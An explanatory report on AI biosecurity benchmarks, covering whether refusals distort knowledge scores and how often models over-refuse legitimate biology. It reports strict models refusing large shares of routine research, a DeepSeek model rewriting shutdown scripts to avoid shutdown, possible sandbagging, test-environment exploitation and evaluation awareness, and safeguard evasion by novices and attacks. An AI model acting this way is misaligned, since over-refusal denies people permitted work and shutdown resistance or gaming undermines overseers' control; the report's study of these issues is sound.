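GPT-5.2 Pro probably knows more of this material than the GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Even if the checkpoint would have answered every question it refused correctly, GPT-5.2 Pro would match it by getting about 15% of the questions it refused itself right, which is roughly a human expert's score. The main reason for doubt is that GPT-5.2 Pro's score has a margin of error of 3.8 points, compared with 0.6 for the checkpoint's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 would need to get 32% and 38% of their refused questions right to reach 53.2%. Both scored well above that on the questions they answered, but a test of rare knowledge could easily include a group of questions on which they would do much worse.

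### More knowledge or easier questions?

A model that refuses many questions may score well on the rest because it knows more. Strictness and knowledge could plausibly go together because developers put their strongest safeguards on the models that worry them most. Zhang and colleagues note that trials in which Claude 4 helped novices contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard. In that case, the model's knowledge contributed to the strictness, whereas the trade-off predicts that stricter models know less.

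Selection bias may also raise the refusal-corrected score of a model that refuses often, if the topics it refuses are the hardest on the exam and it skips questions it would have missed. The bias can lower the score instead if the refused questions are sensitive but easy.

Fable's GPQA results showed no such bias, but GPQA is a general science exam, and the questions a model refuses on a pathogen exam may be quite different.

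SecureBio's results could help settle the matter for MBCT, because the GPT-5.5 checkpoint answered every question on it. Suppose the checkpoint scored 70% on the questions Opus 4 answered and 42% on those Opus 4 refused, for an average of about 56%. Opus 4 would then have answered the easier half of the questions. If the checkpoint scored about the same on both halves, selection would be a much weaker explanation for Opus 4's lead. Repeated runs offer another check. A model may refuse a question in one run and answer it in the next, and its accuracy on those borderline questions is a rough guide to how it would score on the ones it refuses every time.

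### Selection bias in practical tasks

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents that could run code and use biology software over many steps. In one of its three tasks, the agent designs DNA fragments that a laboratory could join into a longer sequence. In another, it writes instructions for a pipetting robot. The third, which concerns getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, is the most obviously open to misuse. Liu and colleagues ran every task ten times per model and gave partial credit. They excluded refusals from the scores, including partial answers in which the model cited safety concerns.

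The fragment design task produced the widest mix of refusal rates. The ranges below apply the same bounds as before.

| Model | Refused | Score on the rest | Range for full ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 71% | 34% to 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 70% | 35% to 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 100% | 42% to 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 91% | 66% to 94% |
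| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 94% | 94% |

Opus 4.6 has the best score, 100% on the part it answered, but it refused most of the task. It would have needed about 93% on the refused part to equal Sonnet 4, which refused nothing, so its score does not show that it was better at design.

Even if Sonnet 4.6, the newer and stricter model, had perfectly completed everything it refused, it would have scored only 85%, compared with 96% for Sonnet 4. The gap therefore can't be explained by which tasks it refused. Sonnet 4.6 wasn't a worse agent in general, since it scored 100% on the robot task, where Sonnet 4 scored 51% and neither model refused. It may have been weaker at this particular kind of design, or it may have been sandbagging in some runs.

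On the third task, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt, although Liu and colleagues had written the prompt to hide its purpose. If they had answered, those three models could have scored anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the results don't measure their ability on this task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused none and scored 78%. Human experts averaged 33% on fragment design, 22% on the third task and 20% with the robot. Liu and colleagues think the coding format lowered some experts' scores.

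### Refusals that contain answers

The bounds assume that a refused question earns no credit, which SecureBio found is often untrue. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint partly or completely refused 23% of its attempts at the third ABC-Bench task, but it typically still submitted a partly correct answer.

The same thing happened more often on ABLE, a set of nine tasks in which an agent uses specialised AI tools to redesign a protein. The checkpoint refused most of these tasks at high rates. If refusals earned no credit, a model that refused 80% of its runs could not score above 20%. On several ABLE tasks, the checkpoint scored above the maximum its refusal rate would have allowed, so some of its refusals must have contained correct material. On one task, the checkpoint stated a refusal in every run, but in some runs it then researched an "alternative" workflow that met many of the criteria for the original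 task.

In another case, the checkpoint declined to recommend a design tool for the stated purpose, then named some generally useful tools, including a correct answer. These replies resemble the safe completions that OpenAI trains for, and they show how much scores depend on what counts as a refusal. SecureBio's refusal-corrected score on ABLE discards any run with a refusal statement, even if the model went on to solve the task, so it leaves out some of the knowledge the model demonstrated. Where the examiners grade the refused runs too, the raw score is a better lower bound on retained knowledge.

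Three SecureBio scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, also spent about 22 hours talking with the two checkpoints. The models generally did well. In one exchange, a checkpoint proposed follow-up experiments that closely matched those in an existing unpublished study. But the scientists could not establish the full extent of the models' knowledge, because the models often refused questions in two of the scientists' virology specialities. The models tended to discuss concepts and withhold practical detail, so the conversations tested conceptual knowledge much better than practical knowledge. Outside virology, where refusals were rarer, the answers were consistently accurate and focused.

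Ordinary users may get past refusals more easily than these results suggest. Zhang and colleagues gave novices access to several leading 2025 models, and 89.6% of them showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. With this help, the novices scored 41.3% on HPCT, close to the models' average of 41.1% when tested alone. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but misleading answers might deter misuse better than refusals do. A model that gave such answers on an exam would appear to be sandbagging.

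### The same checkpoint without refusals

SecureBio's later assessments use a better design. For the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the testers had both the launch candidate and a "railfree" (helpful-only) version of the same checkpoint. The tests included VCT, MBCT and WCB.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) extends this to several configurations of one checkpoint, including one with only the external filters off, one with neither filters nor refusals in biology, and others with the released product's full safeguards. The testers found mixed changes in biological ability relative to earlier models, but no distinct jump.

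SecureBio found a much larger change in refusals. With the external filters off, an early variant rarely refused the ABC-Bench task about DNA orders, while the variants with full safeguards refused it throughout. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI sent back an updated variant that refused every request. OpenAI made this change during less than three weeks of testing. A developer that can raise a refusal rate from near zero to 100% that quickly can change how strict a model looks almost independently of the science it has learned, though only knowledge scores for both variants would show whether the update reduced what the model knows.

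### Scores by model family

SecureBio launched a public dashboard, Trends in Biology, in June 2026. According to SecureBio, it covers nine companies, more than three years of models and over a dozen measures, all run through one pipeline with identical settings. This removes much of the noise in comparing developers' own reports. The dashboard shows that leading models now score higher than the human experts and are still improving. Since the autumn it has also tracked how refusals change after release, as SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes.

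The dashboard also has a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines the tests into one number using the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. This makes model families easier to compare, but if refusals distort the test scores, they distort the index too.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) has the newest comparison of different model families on SecureBio's knowledge tests. Reflection AI tested thirteen open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, including its own, Beam. The scores below give no credit for refusals.

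| Test | Beam | Kimi K3 | Best of the thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 48.5% | 59.3% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| HPCT | 61% | 60% | 61% (Beam) |
| VCT, text questions only | 52% | 50.5% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| WCB | 37.9% | 47.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

Qwen 3.8 Max scored 59% on MBCT and 43.4% on WCB, close behind Kimi K3 on both. It tied with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on HPCT. No family led on every test.

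The VCT figures are not comparable with the April ones, even though Beam and the GPT-5.5 checkpoint both scored 52%. SecureBio released a new 279-question version of the test in July, and Reflection AI used only the 107 questions that need no image. The HPCT questions also came from a July release.

Beam's results show that a strict model doesn't necessarily know less. On BioTIER, SecureBio's benchmark of biology refusals, Beam declined 64.6% of the high-risk requests, while ten of the other twelve models declined 35.9% or fewer. It still came first on HPCT, the test closest to the topics it had learned to refuse. Its lead was tiny, with five models within one point of each other, and it came only eighth on MBCT, so the results don't suggest that strictness improves scores either.

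Reflection AI published Beam's WCB scores with and without refusals. Beam refused 4.9% of the attempts, and leaving those out raises its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8% and its rank from eighth to sixth. Reflection AI warns that scores corrected this way may rest on different questions for different models. Even if Beam had got every refused attempt right, it would have scored 42.8%, still below Qwen 3.8 Max's 43.4%. Refusals could account for a few places in the middle of the ranking, but not for the gap between Beam and the two leaders.

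## Concordia AI's monitoring of fifteen developers: knowledge scores against refusal scores

Beam was one strict model in a group of thirteen. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, compares strictness and ability across a wider set of model families. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform launched in late 2025 with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control (the risk that an AI system escapes human direction).

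The platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score in each area. The capability score comes from tests of what the model can do, and the safety score from tests of how it behaves, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. The platform combines the two in a Risk Index, which is highest for models that are both capable and unsafe.

The separate capability and safety scores are more useful than the index for judging whether strict models know less. Suppose an index multiplied capability by the unsafe share of behaviour. A model with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 70 would have an index of 80 × 0.30 = 24. Its successor's index could fall to 12 because the developer raised safety to 85 without losing capability, or because capability fell to 40 while safety stayed at 70. The successor would know less only in the second case.

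### The 2026 results

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of 2026 while safety on loss of control stagnated. Concordia AI launched a second version of its monitoring platform on July 19, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. If refusals kept improving, capability must have grown faster than they did, unless the new version changed the scale. A trade-off alone would have lowered capability as refusals improved. A rise in both doesn't rule out a trade-off, because better pretraining can add more knowledge each year than safety training removes.

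Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026) covers one model in more depth. DeepSeek commissioned it, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, settled its fee in advance and did not let DeepSeek review the findings. Concordia AI compared the model with its predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It also tested the model with and without guardrails, which are external safeguards that a company can add to a model it serves through an API.

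The DeepSeek model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best proprietary and the best open-weight models in every area. It scored above human baselines on some biology tests. It had considerable chemistry knowledge, but it was not the strongest model tested on difficult reasoning or on knowledge of hazardous compounds. With guardrails on, it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

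A good part of the model's safety came from the guardrails, which don't alter its weights and so can't be the reason it knows less chemistry than its strongest rivals. Without them, it broke safety rules much more often. In one loss-of-control test, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% when the guardrails were on. On a chart of safety against capability, the model would still support the trade-off, since it is at least as safe as its peers and has less dangerous knowledge than the best of them.

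Deliberate attacks on the safeguards lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest recovery in biology. The lower scores don't prove that the model already had the hazardous knowledge, because a model that complies under attack may still give wrong answers. Safety scores depend on the test conditions, so a study correlating strictness with knowledge has to choose which score to use, and the choice could change the ranking of the models.

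The comparison with V4 Pro 0424 is closer to a before-and-after study. Safety improved substantially between the two versions. On harmful manipulation, which the monitoring platform's first report did not cover, the newer model was much more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics. It was also worse at covert manipulation, because its attempts were easier to spot. Both changes fit a trade-off between safety and capability. But this is weak evidence about chemistry or biology, because manipulation is a skill rather than technical knowledge, and the two versions may differ in more than their safety training.

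Concordia AI also checked its test logs for problems that could distort the scores. It looked for refusals on capability tests, which would make a strict model look ignorant. It found that the model sometimes searched directly for answers or exploited weaknesses in the testing environment, which could make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, although few exact shortcuts were present. On some well-known safety tests, the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, so Concordia AI advises caution in reading those results.

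### Which tests measure knowledge and which measure refusal

The platform's first report, on the third quarter of 2025, gives the fullest comparison of model families. Its biology capability tests mostly cover laboratory work, and for chemistry it uses the multiple-choice questions from WMDP. Three other tests measure how often models refuse harmful scientific requests.

| Test | What it measures | Result in the third quarter of 2025 |
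|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench | Knowledge: finding faults in biology protocols | Four models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench, cloning scenarios | Knowledge: planning cloning experiments | Two models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench, SeqQA | Knowledge: understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model 71.5, human experts 79 |
| WMDP, chemistry | Knowledge: facts related to chemical weapons | Little variation between models, slight rise over the year |
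| SciKnowEval | Refusal: harmful biology requests | 40% of models refused over 80%, 35% refused under 50% |
| SOSBench, biology | Refusal: harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused over 80%, 35% refused under 20% |
| SOSBench, chemistry | Refusal: harmful chemistry requests | 30% of models refused over 80%, 25% refused under 40% |

The two biology refusal tests gave different results. On SciKnowEval, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the requests, but only 15% did so on SOSBench. If the same models took both tests, at least a quarter of them exceeded 80% on SciKnowEval but not on SOSBench. A model's refusal rate evidently depends a great deal on the wording and topics of the requests.

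A high refusal rate would make a model look ignorant on the knowledge tests only if the model refused those questions too. That is unlikely on WMDP, because Bowen and colleagues found that models almost never refused its chemistry questions. SecureBio's tests showed that refusals are more likely to lower scores on laboratory tasks that resemble hazardous work.

### Strict families with high scores

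The GPT and Claude families had low Risk Indices in all four areas throughout the year, even though their models were capable. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the best score on SeqQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning was one of two models that beat experts on cloning scenarios, and OpenAI's o4-mini was one of four that beat experts at finding faults in protocols. Models this capable can have low Risk Indices only if their safety scores are high. GPT and Claude were the only families that consistently scored above 80 on StrongReject, which tests whether a model's refusals survive 31 kinds of attack.

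These results are good evidence against the claim that models that refuse more must know less. But OpenAI and Anthropic have larger budgets than most of the other developers, and their models might have known even more with less safety training. The comparison between model families can't test that possibility.

For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, the risk indices for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose early and then fell. Better refusals would lower the biology index, but it would also fall if the newer models had become worse at biology. The biology index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply, so its models may have learned more biology, become less strict, or both. For xAI's Grok, the loss-of-control index rose sharply.

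The highest Risk Index any model had reached rose over the year by 38% in biology, 31% in cyberattacks, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. This record can't fall when most models become safer, so it is a poor measure of the typical model's risk.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. The platform's "Risk Pareto Frontier" is the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Reasoning models made up most of this set, mainly because they were more capable.

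This shows that capability can increase a great deal without a matching change in refusals. It is weaker evidence about knowledge, because a model that reasons at length can better use facts it already has, for example by ruling out wrong options one at a time. Its capability score can therefore rise even if it knows no more than before.

### Does flat chemistry knowledge rule out a trade-off?

In chemistry, WMDP scores barely differed between models, while refusal rates on SOSBench ranged from under 40% to over 80%. This seems to be a simple test, because if refusing more harmful chemistry requests made models know much less chemistry, the models that refused more should have had clearly lower WMDP scores.

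The expected gap in scores depends on how much knowledge models lose as they refuse more. The strictest 30% of models and the most lenient 25% were at least 40 percentage points apart in refusal rate. If every ten points of refusal lowered the exam score by five points, the strict group would have scored at least 20 points lower, which would be hard to miss in scores that hardly vary. That gap would be hidden only if the stricter developers had started with almost exactly that much more knowledge. If every ten points of refusal lowered the score by only one point, the gap could be as small as four points. WMDP has about 400 chemistry questions, so the sampling error in one model's score is about two points, and a four-point gap between groups could easily look like little variation. The results are therefore evidence against a large trade-off but don't rule out a small one.

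The exam may also be too easy to show differences in depth. Suppose that nine in ten of the questions need only general chemistry, which both of two models know, and one in ten needs specialist knowledge. One model knows the answers to 60% of the specialist questions and the other to 20%. With four options and blind guessing on the rest, their scores differ by

0.1 × (0.6 − 0.2) × 0.75 = 0.03,

or three points. On an exam made up only of the specialist questions, they would differ by 30. Safety training could plausibly affect the specialist end first, since that is where the hazardous requests are, and an exam like this one would hardly register the loss.

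The best score on the cyber part of WMDP rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year, so the four-option format doesn't explain the flat scores. After correction for guessing, the share of questions the best model could answer without guessing rose from 59% to 84%. Chemistry scores rose only slightly over the same period. Either models had learned little new chemistry of this kind, or the chemistry questions are worse at detecting it.

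The four 2024 models that Bowen and colleagues compared scored up to 30 points apart on the same chemistry questions. The models that Concordia AI tested were mostly newer, and their scores may have converged, or the two groups may have asked the questions differently.

The small number of developers also limits the comparison. With fifteen independent data points, a correlation between refusal and knowledge must be at least about 0.51, positive or negative, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were −0.3, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in five. Adding more models from the same developers adds less information than the larger sample suggests, because successive models in a family share much of their data and training methods.

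Errors in the scores make the correlation even harder to detect. Suppose the chemistry scores had a standard deviation of three points across models, and sampling error had a standard deviation of two. A true correlation of −0.5 would then appear as about −0.37, below the threshold for fifteen data points. The refusal rates vary much more. The shares in the SOSBench chemistry results imply a standard deviation of at least 15 points, however the models in the middle are distributed. A harder chemistry exam would therefore improve the comparison more than another refusal test would.

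### Safety scores that follow capability

Concordia AI scores capability and safety separately, but the two scores may not be independent. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had already examined dozens of models and safety benchmarks and found that many of the benchmarks mostly track general ability. The title refers to presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

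They first built a single measure of general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve standard benchmarks, including MMLU, a medical exam and school mathematics problems, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. If *z* is a model's rescaled score on benchmark *j* and *w* is the weight of that benchmark, then

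capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂.

This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation between the chat models, and 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have only been pretrained. The scores ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion weights to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, one of the largest open models of the time.

Next, they ranked the models on each safety benchmark, safest first, and used Spearman's correlation to compare that ranking with the ranking by capability. A value of 100% means the two orders are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They made the same comparison with the amount of computing used to train each model, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26.

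To decide what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues looked at tests meant to measure similar things. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low, which happens to be close to the smallest correlation that can be distinguished from zero with 26 independent models.

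Two popular tests of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability and training compute. For MT-Bench, in which language models grade conversations, the correlations were 78.7% with capability and 79.8% with compute. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies, they were 62.1% and 61.5%. People prefer answers from more capable models, so a developer can improve on these tests by training a bigger model. Anyone who used them to measure safety would conclude that safer models know more, which is almost the opposite of a trade-off between safety and knowledge.

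Misuse tests differ because the study ranks the safest model first. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, so a model that does well on it counts as less safe. Its questions also resemble those in the general capability measure. Capability and safety would be expected to correlate negatively on such a test, since a model that knows more biology will usually know more of the dangerous part. That correlation would not show whether the model refuses.

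It is hard to guess whether refusal scores rise or fall with capability. A more capable model may be better at recognising disguised harmful requests, but it may also be better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Ren and colleagues similarly note that more capable systems in general cause fewer accidents but can do more damage when misused. They could not reliably predict which benchmarks would be uncorrelated with capability, and they recommended reporting the correlation for every new safety benchmark.

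The models in their sample range from tiny to large. A correlation that is strong across such a range can almost disappear among models that are all near the frontier, like most of those Concordia AI monitors. The finding on reasoning models a year later suggests that refusals are only weakly linked to capability, since capability rose sharply while safety scores stayed about the same.

Later rankings have kept the two kinds of score separate. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), where most of the study's researchers worked, launched a dashboard for leading models. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, it has one leaderboard each for text, images and risk, with a Risk Index based on six tests of high-risk behaviour. CAIS runs all the models itself on the same tests, as SecureBio does for its dashboard.

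The newest index, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), from December 1, rewards models that refuse harmful requests and also answer harmless ones. SciKnowEval and SOSBench count only how many harmful requests a model declines, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. The new index combines four public tests with one by Artificial Analysis that measures whether models still refuse under common attacks.

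That combined score is a better guide for someone choosing a model, but it would be a poor measure of strictness in a study of the trade-off. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 60% and answers 95%. A simple average gives both 77.5%, although the first is far stricter. More capable models may also score higher, because telling a harmless question about toxins from a harmful one takes some knowledge of toxins. To find out whether training a model to refuse reduces its knowledge, researchers would need separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, along with scores on a hard science exam that the models don't refuse.

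## How much ordinary biology do strict models decline? Three benchmarks of 2026

In 2026 three teams published biology benchmarks that separately measure how often models refuse harmful requests and how often they refuse legitimate ones. SecureBio found that most models answer nearly every harmless question, but the other two teams found that some leading models refuse well over half of ordinary research requests.

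### Where each team drew the line

Fifteen specialists with doctorates hand-wrote the 542 prompts in SecureBio's benchmark, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). The most dangerous 249 cover subjects such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens, and the team wants models to refuse them for all general users. Another 149 cover dual-use biomedical research, which the team wants models to withhold from the public but discuss with verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, and a model should answer them all. They cover 24 themes, from biochemistry to parasitology, with six prompts each. Ten of the themes are deliberately borderline, such as how vaccines work or the history of the treaty against biological weapons.

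To score a reply, the team first checked whether the API had returned a refusal. If not, three small language models voted on whether the reply contained the substance the user had asked for. A reply that gave general or related information instead counted as a refusal, so many safe completions were scored as refusals. A partial answer surrounded by warnings counted as an answer.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) covers only computational protein design. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three. The prompts in a set ask for the same task, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, and differ only in the target. The benign prompt names a human protein. The borderline prompt names a protein from a pathogen that requires a high-containment laboratory or is on a World Health Organization priority list. The dual-use prompt names a toxin or a protein from an organism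 under special government control. Another 15 prompts openly ask for help making something more harmful, and the team expects any well-trained model to refuse at least 95% of these.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which open files and run software over many steps. Its 61 Routine tasks come from published studies. Its 46 Red-Team tasks are fictional and innocuously worded, with a hazard that an agent can discover only by analysing the attached data. The team ran every task three times on 16 pairings of a model with an agent program.

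Refusals interrupt the work of the people who made RefusalBench and BioSecBench-Refusal. Weidener's team, at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, reports that one provider refused prompts that another answered fluently in the same week. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a partner in BioSecBench-Refusal, on using leading models for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration." SecureBio exists to prevent biological disasters, and several AI companies helped fund its benchmark, BioTIER, though they had no say over the prompts or analysis. SecureBio unsurprisingly classes more of biology as something to refuse.

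### What the models refused

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from 10 developers. On the 398 prompts that models should refuse for general users under BioTIER, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, and Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, 76.3%. The paper calls over-refusal a minority failure mode. That is true of the field as a whole, but the models that over-refuse are mainly those with the highest refusal rates on dangerous prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7% of the harmless prompts, and the other strict Claude models answered between 86% and 89%.

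The strictest models are also among the most capable. No open-weight model refused half of the dangerous prompts, and the strictest of them, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1%. Larger models were often much stricter than smaller ones in the same family. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the dangerous prompts and the smaller Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%, while GPT-5 refused 73.4% and GPT-5 mini 46.9%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the Claude pattern to Anthropic's decision to put its strongest protections on its most capable models. Refusal rates also rose between generations, from roughly 9–12% for the Gemini 2.5 models to 45–54% for the Gemini 3 models.

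Newer and larger models usually know more biology, so these refusal rates would probably rise with exam scores because of the developers' policies, whatever effect refusal training has on knowledge.

Strict models refuse much more legitimate work on *RefusalBench*, from Applied Scientific Intelligence. Its live table, which adds newer models to those in the paper, lists nine models that refuse at least 95% of the openly harmful prompts. These nine refuse between 3% (xAI's Grok 4.20) and 91% (Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) of the benign prompts. The five Claude models in the group refuse between 32% and 77%, and GPT-5.5 refuses 58%. Most of the other models refuse almost no benign prompts, but several of them also comply with nearly all of the openly harmful ones.

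On BioSecBench-Refusal, the 16 pairings refused between 7% and 74% of the Routine tasks, which come from published research, and between 1% and 62% of the Red-Team tasks, which contain hidden threats. The Claude Opus models refused the most on both sets. Nearly every pairing refused more of the Routine tasks than of the Red-Team tasks, and the gap widened as the organisms involved went from ones that are safe to handle on an open bench to ones that need high containment.

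Across the pairings, the refusal rates for threats and for legitimate work had a correlation of 0.91, so about 83% of the variation in one rate is predictable from the other. This is a concern because the rate for legitimate work was the higher of the two. A high correlation alone would not be, since the rates would also rise together if every pairing refused most threats, allowed most routine work, and differed only in overall caution. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the same surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal.

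### One score for two kinds of error

A model can err by answering a dangerous prompt or by refusing a harmless one. Weidener and colleagues combine the two errors in Youden's J, a measure from medical diagnostics:

*J* = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused.

A perfect model has a *J* of 1. A model that refuses at random scores 0, however often it refuses, and one that refuses benign prompts more often than dual-use ones scores below 0. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and 3.0% of the benign ones, so its *J* is 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787, the best of the 19 models in the paper. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% and 91.5%, which gives 0.038. Kimi has the highest overall refusal rate, and Grok has the seventh highest.

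The result depends on which prompts represent dangerous requests. The paper mainly uses the dual-use prompts, and the live table uses the openly harmful ones.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Openly harmful refused | *J*, dual-use | *J*, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
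| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks near the bottom of this group on the first version of *J* and second on the other. It refuses open requests for harm but helps with most design work on toxins and dangerous pathogens. Whether that help is a fault is debatable, because the dual-use prompts are set in legitimate research, and someone who designs a protein that binds a toxin may be developing an antidote. Weidener and colleagues concede that they can't tell justified refusals from excessive ones on these prompts without experts to judge each case, so the first version may penalise Gemini for giving legitimate help.

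*J* also gives equal weight to the two errors, although real users send far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. As an invented example, suppose one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous and a service receives a million requests. At the rates in the table, Opus 4.7 would refuse all 100 dangerous requests and about 766,000 harmless ones, while Grok 4.20 would refuse about 82 dangerous requests and 30,000 harmless ones. Opus 4.7 would therefore stop about 18 more dangerous requests but refuse about 736,000 more harmless ones. Someone who thinks one of those 18 could start a pandemic might accept that trade-off, but *J* can't show whether it is worthwhile.

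Changing the prompts can also reverse a ranking. On BioTIER, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94.9% of the dangerous prompts and at most 13.7% of the harmless ones, which gives it a *J* of at least 0.81. Grok 4.20 reached 0.78 at best. On the live RefusalBench table, Grok scores 0.97 and Opus 4.8 scores 0.43.

### Why the benchmarks disagree about over-refusal

BioTIER and RefusalBench tested many of the same models within about three months of each other.

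| Model | Harmless prompts refused, BioTIER | Benign prompts refused, RefusalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 2% or less | 57.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 2% or less | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 2% or less | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2% to 5% | 3.0% |

GPT-5.5 also refused 44% of the Routine tasks on BioSecBench-Refusal, so its low rate on BioTIER is the odd one out.

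Much of the disagreement comes from what each team means by harmless. BioTIER's dual-use set includes general methods for engineering viruses and making animal models of severe human disease, which are everyday work in some laboratories. BioTIER counts refusals of these prompts as correct, so a model could refuse all 149 without losing a point for over-refusal, yet be nearly useless to a virologist. Wintermute and colleagues took many of their Routine tasks from this sort of research. They do not claim that the tasks are perfectly safe, and they say that a careful developer might refuse some. They argue that refusing published methods makes a model stricter than the journals that printed them.

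RefusalBench is also almost entirely about protein engineering, while BioTIER has only six harmless prompts on the subject. Sonnet 4.6 refused three of the six and Opus 4.7 refused two. A prompt counts as refused if the model declined it in at least seven of ten runs. Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on these prompts is roughly in line with its RefusalBench rate, though six prompts are too few to conclude much from.

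SecureBio stresses that most of the harmless prompts that strict models refuse are close to dangerous topics. The paper's counts partly support this. Sonnet 4.6 refused 23 of the 60 harmless prompts close to dangerous topics (38%) and 10 of the 84 on ordinary subjects such as structural biology and stem cells (12%). For Opus 4.7 the rates were 35% and 8%. Even 8% is a lot of ordinary questions for a student or a clinician to have refused.

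Even within protein design, refusal rates varied widely by type of job. When the target was a human protein, the four Claude models in the RefusalBench paper refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. They refused every request to make a protein more stable, though the benchmark has only three sets of these requests. Weidener and colleagues had ranked the jobs beforehand by how directly someone could use the output, and refusals broadly followed that ranking. A benchmark with more enzyme design and less structure prediction would have given Claude an even higher refusal rate.

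External safeguards account for many of these refusals. On the Routine tasks, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's attempts, while the model itself declined only 4%. In the RefusalBench paper, 99.8% of Claude's refusals cited safety policy, which the team attributes to a few standard templates. Weidener and colleagues therefore say their results measure each company's access route, including its filters, and not just the model's weights.

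Filters that react to wording would produce the pattern on BioSecBench-Refusal. The routine tasks often use terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", whereas the Red-Team tasks avoid them and hide the hazard in a file. But a list of forbidden words can't easily explain why Claude refused enzyme design and allowed structure prediction for harmless human proteins. The filter, or the model behind it, seems to respond to the kind of task as well. Weidener and colleagues did not reword their prompts to test this, so they can't rule out that certain words in the design requests triggered it.

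SecureBio sent its prompts through the same companies' filters, so the filters can't explain the disagreement by themselves. BioTIER's harmless prompts are less likely to trip the filters because they tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its dangerous ones, and a question about how something works trips a filter less often than a request to make something. Claude models are a partial exception. Marshall and colleagues found that they refuse conceptual questions more often than other developers' models do, which fits their lower scores on the harmless set.

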